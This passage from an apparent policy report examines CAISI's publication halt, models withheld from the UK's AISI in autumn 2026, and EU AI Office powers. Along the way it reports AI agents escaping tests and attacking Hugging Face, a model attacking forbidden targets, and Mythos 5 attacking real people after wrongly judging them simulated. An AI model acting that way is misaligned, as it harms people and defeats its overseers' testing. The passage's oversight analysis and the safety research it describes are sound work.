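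The order rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would apparently be within the framework. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as "voluntary in form" but as creating significant new government machinery.

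Industry influenced the length of the review. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. David Sacks, a technology investor who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, persuaded Trump to delay signing the order, arguing that a voluntary system could become mandatory in practice. Elon Musk, whose company xAI had just agreed to CAISI's tests, also spoke to Trump by phone about the order, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Top Trump artificial intelligence adviser to leave the White House*.

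The order gave CAISI's parent agency only a consulting role, and some administration officials thought it assigned CAISI's existing work to a new group, according to the Journal. CISA, one of the agencies in charge, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June the Journal, citing anonymous sources, reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration put the order into effect. CAISI could continue testing models and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, neither confirmed nor denied the report, and said the "entire administration is working closely together".

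The only reported reason is that the administration was still implementing the order. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. A national security memo from the same period fits their view, because its section on AI threats mentions security officials but not CAISI.

Security, the other obvious reason, doesn't explain a halt to all public assessments. A detailed account of a model's hacking ability or a flaw in its safeguards could help an attacker, but the administration evidently didn't consider scores on hacking tests too dangerous to release. CAISI published Mythos Preview's scores in July, as a comparison in its report on GLM-5.2, and AISI had already published results for the model in April.

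### What appeared after the halt

| Date in 2026 | Published work | Models it assessed | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | One Chinese open-weight model | CAISI |
| 23 July | Preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 | One Chinese model, a few days before its planned open-weight release | AISI and CAISI |
| September | Estimate of how far GLM-5.3 lagged behind US models | One Chinese open-weight model | CAISI, as The Straits Times reported |
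| 28 October | DualChem, a chemistry benchmark | About 30 frontier models | Scale AI |

In practice, the halt was narrower than some accounts imply, because CAISI still published assessments of Chinese models. The first of these reports came out two weeks before the executive order's 60-day deadline. The administration may have exempted Chinese models, which the AI Action Plan called for CAISI to assess, or relaxed the instruction after complaints.

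The public reports mentioned US models less and less. The GLM-5.2 report gave scores for named US models, but the Kimi K3 assessment six days later did not name them. The change might reflect tighter secrecy, or an agreement with AISI or the developers.

CAISI had largely stopped reporting on American models before the halt. Its last full reports on them seem to be the two it wrote with AISI in 2024. The halt mainly removed CAISI's freedom to publish a warning if it found something serious.

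Findings can also reach the public through research agreements. The DualChem benchmark came from one that CAISI made in February 2025 with Scale AI, which builds AI tests for companies and governments. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale wrote 600 questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Models often recognised that a question was risky and answered it anyway.

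This useful finding about safeguards came out during the halt. But Scale also works for private companies, so the public depended on a firm with its own commercial interests to publish it.

### The letters from Congress

Members of both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, on 26 June. He argued that open findings help later researchers, and that CAISI had become a trusted resource for America's leading AI companies. He supported the NSA's role and asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", which would allow secrecy where security required it.

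Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to ask for the specific reasons for blocking the reports and removing the page about the agreements. He also asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP released the letter. Under the AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to run such tests and publish the results "as appropriate", so leaving them out went against the administration's stated policy.

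Khanna wanted answers by 1 September. When the Associated Press described Congress's questions in November, it did not mention any reply.

Both letters took their examples from Chinese models, which is a sensible way to appeal to this administration. But the case for publication is strongest for American models, because outsiders can test most of the Chinese ones themselves. Khanna's party, the Democrats, will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and could then demand the documents that he could only request. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats are planning investigations of AI companies.

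### A review for closed models only

The order's 60-day deadline passed on 1 August without a public announcement. Three days later White House officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta to settle how the review would work. The review was to cover only closed models, according to *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), an AFP story carried by TechCentral.ie. The story suggests the administration probably wanted to help American open models compete with Chinese ones.

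The exemption makes little difference to Chinese models, because their developers were unlikely to submit them to the US government anyway. It matters more for American open models, such as those from Meta and Nvidia. Nobody can recall an open model once it is released, so a review before release is more valuable for open models than for closed ones.

Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, criticised the plan for a different reason. He wrote that a voluntary process limited to closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies, and that US law still provided no predictable process.

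Under the plan, the government also publishes findings on Chinese models while reviewing the leading American ones in secret. Political control is enough to explain this difference, but the American companies might have chosen the same arrangement.

### Who runs the centre

CAISI had no stable leadership during this period. Chris Fall, who became director after the White House pushed out Collin Burns, resigned on 20 July after about three months. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, called it a delicate moment for federal technology policy. Khanna wrote in one part of his letter that Fall resigned and in another that the White House reportedly ousted him, but resignation is better supported. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director.

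Control of CAISI had started to move to the White House before Fall left. In about April, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage it, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarises a story by the news site The Information. If that is right, Cairncross already had some authority over CAISI when he told it to stop publishing.

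The same 12 October story said the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to White House decisions on AI.

On 8 November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), citing two anonymous former officials, reported that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. This may be the same change that The Information described. An informal arrangement would leave few records of who told CAISI to do what.

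Less than two weeks later, Cairncross was leaving too. Trump supported removing him because he lacked the credentials for the job, according to a person familiar with the decision cited in *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, another Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. His successor, Kirsten Davies, came from the Defense Department. The instruction to stop publishing was tied to the executive order, so his departure does not necessarily end it.

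### Political control and industry influence

The halt fits political control much better than capture by industry. Daniel Carpenter's standard for capture would require evidence that companies wanted the halt and helped bring it about. The available evidence suggests otherwise. Companies including OpenAI told administration officials that it was important to preserve CAISI's power, and OpenAI publicly called for CAISI to have more money and responsibilities. Cairncross, who reportedly gave the instruction, had at times clashed with technology officials over how to increase oversight of their models.

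The executive order's shorter review period is better evidence of industry influence. Companies wanted the government to have less time for review, people with industry ties lobbied the president, and he cut the limit from 90 days to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days. This doesn't prove capture. A long review also delays the trusted partners who need the model to defend their networks, so it is debatable whether 90 days would have served the public better.

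Critics told the Associated Press that CAISI's findings could be "altered or muted in deference to the tech industry" under the new reporting arrangement. A company unhappy with CAISI could then complain to the White House instead of threatening to withdraw its models. Sacks and Musk have already shown that people with industry ties can reach the president directly. There is no evidence so far that any company has used this route to change a finding.

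### How secrecy can help developers

A company can benefit from secrecy it did not request. If CAISI finds that a model's safeguards are weak, it won't tell customers or competitors, and the company can still truthfully say that the government tested its model. Yew and Judge describe a circle in which official testing makes voluntary arrangements look dependable. Secrecy strengthens this circle because nobody can check how the model did.

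Secrecy also protects a company from public comparisons of its models. AISI was free to publish, so it could tell the public that GPT-6 Astra attacked forbidden targets more often than earlier OpenAI models. If CAISI alone had run that test, customers would have had to rely on OpenAI's account.

But the companies also lose from the halt, because a favourable report from a government tester is of little use to them if nobody can read it. Developers with strong safeguards lose the most. AI analysts told the Journal that companies may also worry that security officials will judge a model too risky and slow its release. This helps explain why OpenAI defended CAISI, which already had working relationships with developers. OpenAI's reported requests concerned CAISI's resources and role, though, and the Journal does not say that OpenAI asked for the reports to resume.

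The NSA director's control over the assessments could harm safety as well as companies. In 2025 CAISI told OpenAI about the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. If an assessment stays classified, the company's engineers may not learn what they need to repair.

### What outsiders can no longer check

Suppose that CAISI tests 40 models and eight have a serious flaw. An independent centre might publish warnings about six of them, while a centre captured by the companies might publish warnings about only two. Outsiders who knew of some of the flaws from other sources could eventually notice the difference. If the White House forbids publication, both centres publish nothing, and outsiders can't tell them apart.

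| Possible sign of capture | What outsiders need to see | What the halt leaves them |
|---|---|---|
| Softened findings | CAISI's account of a model and someone else's | Little on American models to compare |
| Topics avoided | What CAISI tests for in each company's models | Its test subjects for Chinese models only |
| A developer's framing adopted | CAISI's methods and thresholds | Methods for Chinese models, while the NSA and other agencies set the cyber threshold in secret |
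| Access lost after criticism | A critical report, followed by a change in access | No new critical reports on American companies |

The halt also protects CAISI from one suspicion, since its staff can't soften a public report they aren't allowed to write. Their silence about a model since June therefore isn't evidence for or against their independence, but the halt leaves them no way to demonstrate it.

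Other testers can fill only part of the gap. AISI publishes findings on American models, but in the autumn the US government reportedly asked developers to withhold some models from it. Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted outside evaluation firms but can limit these firms' access or stop using them. In November New York launched the first state-run testing programme. It can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, so it can't examine unreleased models.

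### The case for working closer to the White House

Supporters of the new arrangement argue that it could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The case for prominence is fairly strong, because CAISI had good testers but little influence when it worked only through the Commerce Department. In the dispute over Mythos and Fable, Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic, but the treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and other political figures fought over the outcome. Officials who work beside the people making such decisions are more likely to get test results to them in time.

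It isn't clear that CAISI moved to the right part of the White House, though. In early October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy and named four officials to lead it, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Neither Kratsios nor Cairncross was one of them. The force reports directly to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

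There is less evidence about money. The administration asked for a larger CAISI budget before the reported plan to move its officials, and Congress must approve any increase.

The British example suggests that a testing institute can be close to the head of government and still publish its findings. AISI has been part of the Cabinet Office since July 2026, and it published its incident report in August and its findings on GPT-6 Astra in September. CAISI's supporters could reasonably want it to have both influence and publication too. So far the White House has moved CAISI closer to its own officials without restoring its freedom to report on American models.

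## The models withheld from the UK institute in autumn 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without AISI having tested it. Just over three weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head, Sean Cairncross, had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. In October a British minister announced that AISI's access was secure. Over the summer before the dispute, the US government had taken much more control over who could use the most capable American models.

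### The June directive on Anthropic's models

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

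Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the order by citing technologies "essential to the national security of the United States", according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Anthropic complained that his letter gave no details of the security concern. The problem seems to have been a narrow jailbreak, according to a letter from five Democratic senators published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). The Commerce Department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

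AISI had tested both models before Anthropic released them. A government minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with that access, according to Westminster Brief's transcript of the debate. As worded, the directive covered AISI's British staff like any other foreigners, but the minister did not tell peers whether it had interrupted their work.

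The directive showed that the US government could cut off a model that a developer was willing to share. In July, Oxford researchers cited the episode as an example when they warned Parliament that Britain couldn't rely on access to the most advanced AI, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*.

### Government influence over early users

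In June the administration also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that the request came from Cairncross's office and the White House science office, and called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases.

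In July CNBC, citing two anonymous sources, reported that the government would also have to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, the programmes through which the companies share their strongest cyber models with selected organisations. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, a White House official replied that participation was voluntary and that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases". Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* quotes an official as saying that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies".

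Both accounts could be accurate. A company has no legal duty to accept an informal request, but in June Anthropic had lost worldwide use of two models within hours of receiving a formal order. The senators seem to have had this kind of pressure in mind. They asked the administration which legal powers it relied on when it sought changes to a model while raising the prospect of export controls if the company refused. They also asked how it would avoid disrupting allies' access.

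### Mythos 5.1 and the de Zoete letter

Mythos 5.1 has relaxed safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to approved organisations in Project Glasswing. The Financial Times reported that the company had declined to let AISI test it but had given access to similar US organisations. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI had also been left out of testing before the release of Claude 3 in 2024, although IT Pro called Mythos 5.1 the first such case for an Anthropic model. Since Claude 3, AISI had come to expect early access to Anthropic's models.

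In its public announcement, Anthropic described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The company added that it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. It gave AISI no explanation, according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit.

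AISI's fullest public response was a letter from its director, Henry de Zoete, to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, had written on 7 September to complain that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the release that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model" (The Tribune, *Build machines that serve us*). He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. He also wrote that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test models that represented industry-wide jumps in ability (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*).

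His point about other countries is some reassurance, because it means Anthropic did not single AISI out. It also means that by September Anthropic was treating AISI like any other foreign body. In April, AISI had been the only government organisation outside the US that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos Preview, according to the New York Times report on AISI, which The Star also carried.

### The request reported on 24 September

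On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico published its story two days later, citing a person familiar with the matter and an unnamed senior administration official. The official said the US wanted to review new models and secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. The official added that this was "because they're American companies" and had been the policy for every new frontier model.

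A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan. Neither company would comment, and the White House left questions from Politico and Bloomberg unanswered. The evidence therefore varies from claim to claim:

| Claim | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before release | De Zoete's letter and Anthropic's announcement | Confirmed |
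| The White House asked both companies to hold new models until a US review | Two anonymous sources in Politico and a British official in Bloomberg | Well supported, but no named US official has confirmed it |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request | Politico's reading that Anthropic "appears" to have complied | Plausible |
| AISI did not test Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol before release | Press reports that drew on the Politico story | Unconfirmed |

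The last claim spread quickly. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote that AISI would not get to test the new models, and counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. But Politico had reported a request, and had named only Mythos 5.1 as withheld. According to The Indian Express, ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

The official's description of a settled policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's testing record. AISI published its results on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, and the institute tested Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their release. These tests are consistent with the official's account only if US agencies had finished with each model first, or if the White House was not yet applying the policy strictly.

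The US had a reasonable case for going first, because a model that can attack networks endangers American systems as soon as someone misuses it, and early access gives defenders a head start. The case for keeping the model from AISI in the meantime is weaker, since AISI is a tester and was already helping developers find flaws. US officials might have worried about AISI's security after agents left one of its tests in July, but neither the official nor Anthropic gave that as a reason.

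Even a temporary hold could have done lasting damage to AISI's work. If a developer finished a model 30 days before launch and the US review took 20 days, AISI would have ten days to test it. If the developer finished only 14 days before launch, the same review would leave AISI no access before release. CAISI had only a few dozen technical staff and no permanent director, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of the Politico story, so a slow review was a real possibility.

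### Whether Anthropic or the White House decided

Anthropic controlled Mythos 5.1, and no law required it to give AISI access. OpenAI was dealing with the same White House, but it let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it on 3 September, two days after Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. This is the best evidence that developers still had a choice. Anthropic could also have held the launch until AISI had tested the model, although that would have delayed access for its American customers too.

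Another possible explanation is that Anthropic withheld its next model to punish AISI. Four weeks before the release, AISI had reported that Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in its July incident. Anthropic has not explained its decision, which leaves room for that suspicion.

Several facts weigh against the idea that Anthropic withheld the model out of annoyance at AISI's report. Anthropic kept the model from every organisation outside the US, and it said publicly that it was working with the US government on wider access. The White House request also covered OpenAI, which had less reason to resent the report. The British government later negotiated with Washington as well as with the companies, which it would hardly have needed to do if Anthropic had acted alone.

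The companies had to choose between disappointing AISI and angering the White House. In the earlier example of a harsh report, a developer would lose 5 units by walking away from AISI. Suppose it would lose 100 units from another order like June's. It would then do better to withhold its model if it thought defying the White House raised the chance of such an order by more than 5 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but a company that had gone through June would readily believe the risk was high enough to justify withholding its model.

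Anthropic probably made the decision within limits set by the White House. If so, this was mainly political control by a foreign government, exercised through Anthropic's control of the model. It differs from capture by industry because a developer could want AISI to test its model and still refuse. AISI is usually protected by the value developers place on its approval, but that protection does not work here because the White House has its own testers.

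### What AISI could still do

AISI lost the chance to test a model that ordinary customers couldn't buy, so it couldn't test the model after launch either. The model's relaxed safeguards would also have made testing it more informative. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol were a smaller problem because, even if the companies had withheld them before launch, AISI could presumably test them afterwards as a customer, though with their safeguards on and too late to influence the release.

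The institute could also keep working on models it already had. On 28 September, four days after the Politico story, it published its finding that GPT-6 Astra attacked forbidden targets more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. In October it published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study of why Mythos 5 had targeted real people in July. The study recreated the original test in simulation and examined the model's reasoning.

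Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often decided that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other developers behaved similarly. They therefore advised testers to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model seems to know that it is in one. This advice makes it harder for any developer to dismiss an embarrassing test by saying that the model knew it was in a simulation.

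This work needed no new access, but it will not tell ministers what the next model can do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI can do much more than test models before release. They suggest that it could help British firms that check AI systems, using its Inspect software as a common standard, and help set the requirements those firms would have to meet for the national accreditation body to certify them. It could also lead research on verifying how companies develop AI and on tracing what AI agents do. They warn against spreading its technical staff too thinly, and ministers would need to widen its remit for some of this work.

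Those roles would make AISI useful to more people and harder to shut out without anyone noticing. But its advice on standards would carry less authority if its staff no longer saw the strongest models. British firms that wanted to test an unreleased American model would have the same access problem.

### Restraint in public statements

AISI and the British government were careful in public. De Zoete said Anthropic had made clear that it was withholding Mythos 5.1 from AISI, but he did not criticise the company. He said AISI was in "daily conversation" with its industry partners, including Anthropic. When asked about Mythos 5.1, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and had tested Astra the week before.

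Ministers were no more direct. On 9 September the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the withheld model in the Commons. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also provide solutions, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Later that month he told the UN General Assembly that AISI worked closely with the US and the leading laboratories.

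Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had written a blunter letter on 4 September, published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient. Her main concern was the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. She also called it a clear conflict of interest that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funder.

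Fear of losing more access could explain AISI's restraint, which would be a drawback of depending on developers. Diplomacy could explain it too, because the government was asking Washington to change its mind and a public quarrel with Trump or Anthropic might have made that harder. AISI's director is also a civil servant, who would not normally criticise an allied government on his own initiative.

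AISI was restrained about the politics of access, but it does not seem to have softened its test results. In late September, when softer findings might have helped it win back favour, it published an unflattering comparison of OpenAI's models. The October study of Mythos 5, published soon after access was restored, named Anthropic's model in the title. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described AISI that same day as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder.

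### How access came back

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position. The next day, in a speech at Imperial College London, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Narayan 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). He said the government had worked with Washington and the laboratories over the previous weeks to "retain" AISI's access to the most powerful models before release.

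Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the first report and the restoration, measuring from the Politico story to the Telegraph's. That count measures the public dispute well, but not the gap in testing. Narayan's speech came 41 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1, and he did not say whether AISI had received that model.

Narayan's announcement was also weaker evidence than it appeared that access had been fully restored, because the only model he named came from Google, which was not one of the two companies in the Politico report. IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* nonetheless reported that AISI once again had access to major US models before release. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*, based on a news agency report, also said the White House had reversed its ban after lobbying by Narayan.

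The lobbying took place in at least two settings. Burnham met Trump at the UN General Assembly in New York on 22 September, two days before the Politico story, and King Charles hosted leading AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland. Narayan credited the King's gathering with bringing ministers and technology executives together and helping to secure the breakthrough. AISI's technical reputation probably helped too, but the British account is mostly about ministers and the King persuading people in person.

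When asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan replied that anyone who relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was very confident that AISI could test the latest generation of models, but he described conversations rather than binding terms. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute noted that his wider package of protections created no new regulatory powers and placed no obligations on AI developers. Cairncross, whose office reportedly made the September request, was removed in November, and the British government has since had to deal with a successor.

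Since October the prime minister has become more involved. On 28 November Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two days later, at his request, AISI published its letter to him about the growing risks. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, AISI warned in the letter that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems. AISI had been polite about its own exclusion, but the letter judged the whole industry harshly.

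Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street, and AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If several governments come to rely on AISI's tests, its access to models would have broader political support, because withholding them would offend more than one ally. That access would still depend on ministers staying on good terms with Washington, so the British government could put pressure on AISI if one of its reports embarrassed the White House.

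## What legal powers of access would change

Anthropic broke no British law when it kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI in September 2026, because AISI has no legal right of access to models. In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for companies that develop general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and access to models, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses.

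Until then the Commission depended on companies' goodwill, as AISI does. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI gave it access to a new model, but the Commission had no access to Mythos Preview, according to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. In April the Commission was still talking to Anthropic about cybersecurity models the company had not made available in the EU, according to RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*.

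### What the Commission can demand

The AI Act sets out the Commission's powers in stages, which Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes as follows:

1. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to hand over technical documentation, summaries of training data and other evidence that it is following the law.
2. Before asking for a model, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.
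3. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents are insufficient, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists warns of a serious risk. It can appoint outside experts and demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.
4. Under Article 93, the Commission can order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them legally binding.

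The Commission normally gets access to a model only after it has read the developer's documents. A developer whose paperwork looks complete might never have to give outsiders access to its model, so the AI Office still needs people who can spot what is missing. A draft of the procedural rules covered access to source code, model weights and the computers that host them, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. That would be white-box access, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentioned giving AISI or CAISI in 2025.

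The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that the maximum for Google's parent company, Alphabet, would exceed €9 billion. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 101* applies the same limit to refusing to provide documents or access and to supplying misleading information, although Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing documents or access.

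A fine deters a company only if the company thinks it is likely enough to be fined. Suppose a developer has a turnover of €20 billion, so the maximum fine is €600 million, and hiding an embarrassing test result is worth €100 million to it. If money were its only concern, it would hand over the result only if it thought the chance of a maximum fine was greater than one in six.

### The first requests

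The Commission first used these powers in the last week of August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had asked AI developers about their safety practices, though Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August. The safety questions covered how developers protect their models from theft by people or by AI, what access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor models after release.

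A separate set of questions concerned copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said that about 10 companies had received the safety questions and about 20 had received the copyright questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. The Commission also sent guidance on how an outside evaluation should work.

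*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about the summer's incidents, in which their agents had escaped from tests. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

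Virkkunen said the companies had been reporting incidents, as the Act requires, but that Brussels still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A legal right to information does not help regulators when the developer never collected that information.

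The Commission has not announced an evaluation under Article 92, a breach of the Act or a fine. So far it has mostly received the companies' own accounts of themselves. Four months is too short to call the powers a failure, since investigations under EU law usually start with questions. But over the same period AISI, which has no legal powers, ran its own test of GPT-6 Astra before release and published a result that contradicted OpenAI's.

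### What the AI Office still lacks

The AI Office has over 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The AI Office has the legal powers but fewer people to work on safety than AISI, which has about 200 staff. If all 40 only read the safety answers, there would be about four for each company. The AI Office could therefore face the information overload that Wendy Wagner describes, caused by documents it requested.

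The EU AI Office has trouble recruiting. In Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, Siddhi Pal of the European think tank Interface says that few AI experts have European nationality and that many of those who do move to the United States for higher pay. Others prefer cities such as London or Paris to Brussels. The research group Pour Demain has recommended that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph.

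Outside testers could help, and the European Commission has put out a tender for technical assistance on AI safety, including evaluating agents. But Christoph describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even thinner than the AI Office's own staff. Many of those evaluators also work with the developers, so the AI Office could avoid relying on a company's staff but still depend on people who need that company's goodwill for their next project.

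The biggest gap is that the AI Act generally exempts testing and development before a model's release, which is when AISI does its most useful work. The July incident at Hugging Face also happened at this stage, during an internal evaluation of OpenAI's agents in which one of the models was unreleased.

A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Some legal experts disagree. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* notes that the exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, although it is unclear whether an accidental escape counts as such a test. On the Commission's reading, the AI Office can ask after an escape what went wrong, but has no clear right to test the model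 beforehand.

The AI Office also depends on the developers for its standards. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that companies still partly decide what counts as a safe model, a conclusive test or a good moment to stop testing, and do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public list of such choices, so that outsiders could compare them without the law dictating them. In an open letter in November, three research groups wrote that the strictest duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check these, including claims about computing power and test results.

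The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, is also vague about how much outside evaluators should see. It requires "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues suggest that these three standards correspond to black-box, grey-box and white-box access. If the Commission accepted that reading, a company could meet the lowest standard by giving evaluators only black-box access.

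### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration had far more authority over Boeing than the AI Office has over any developer. An airliner cannot carry passengers until the agency certifies its design, and the agency can ground aircraft already in service. Yet it certified the 737 MAX without fully understanding one of the plane's flight-control systems. Two of the planes crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

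The system, known as MCAS, automatically pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing first designed it for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, then extended it to low speeds and made it much more powerful. In both accidents, a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered it repeatedly.

Official inquiries found several reasons why the FAA knew too little:

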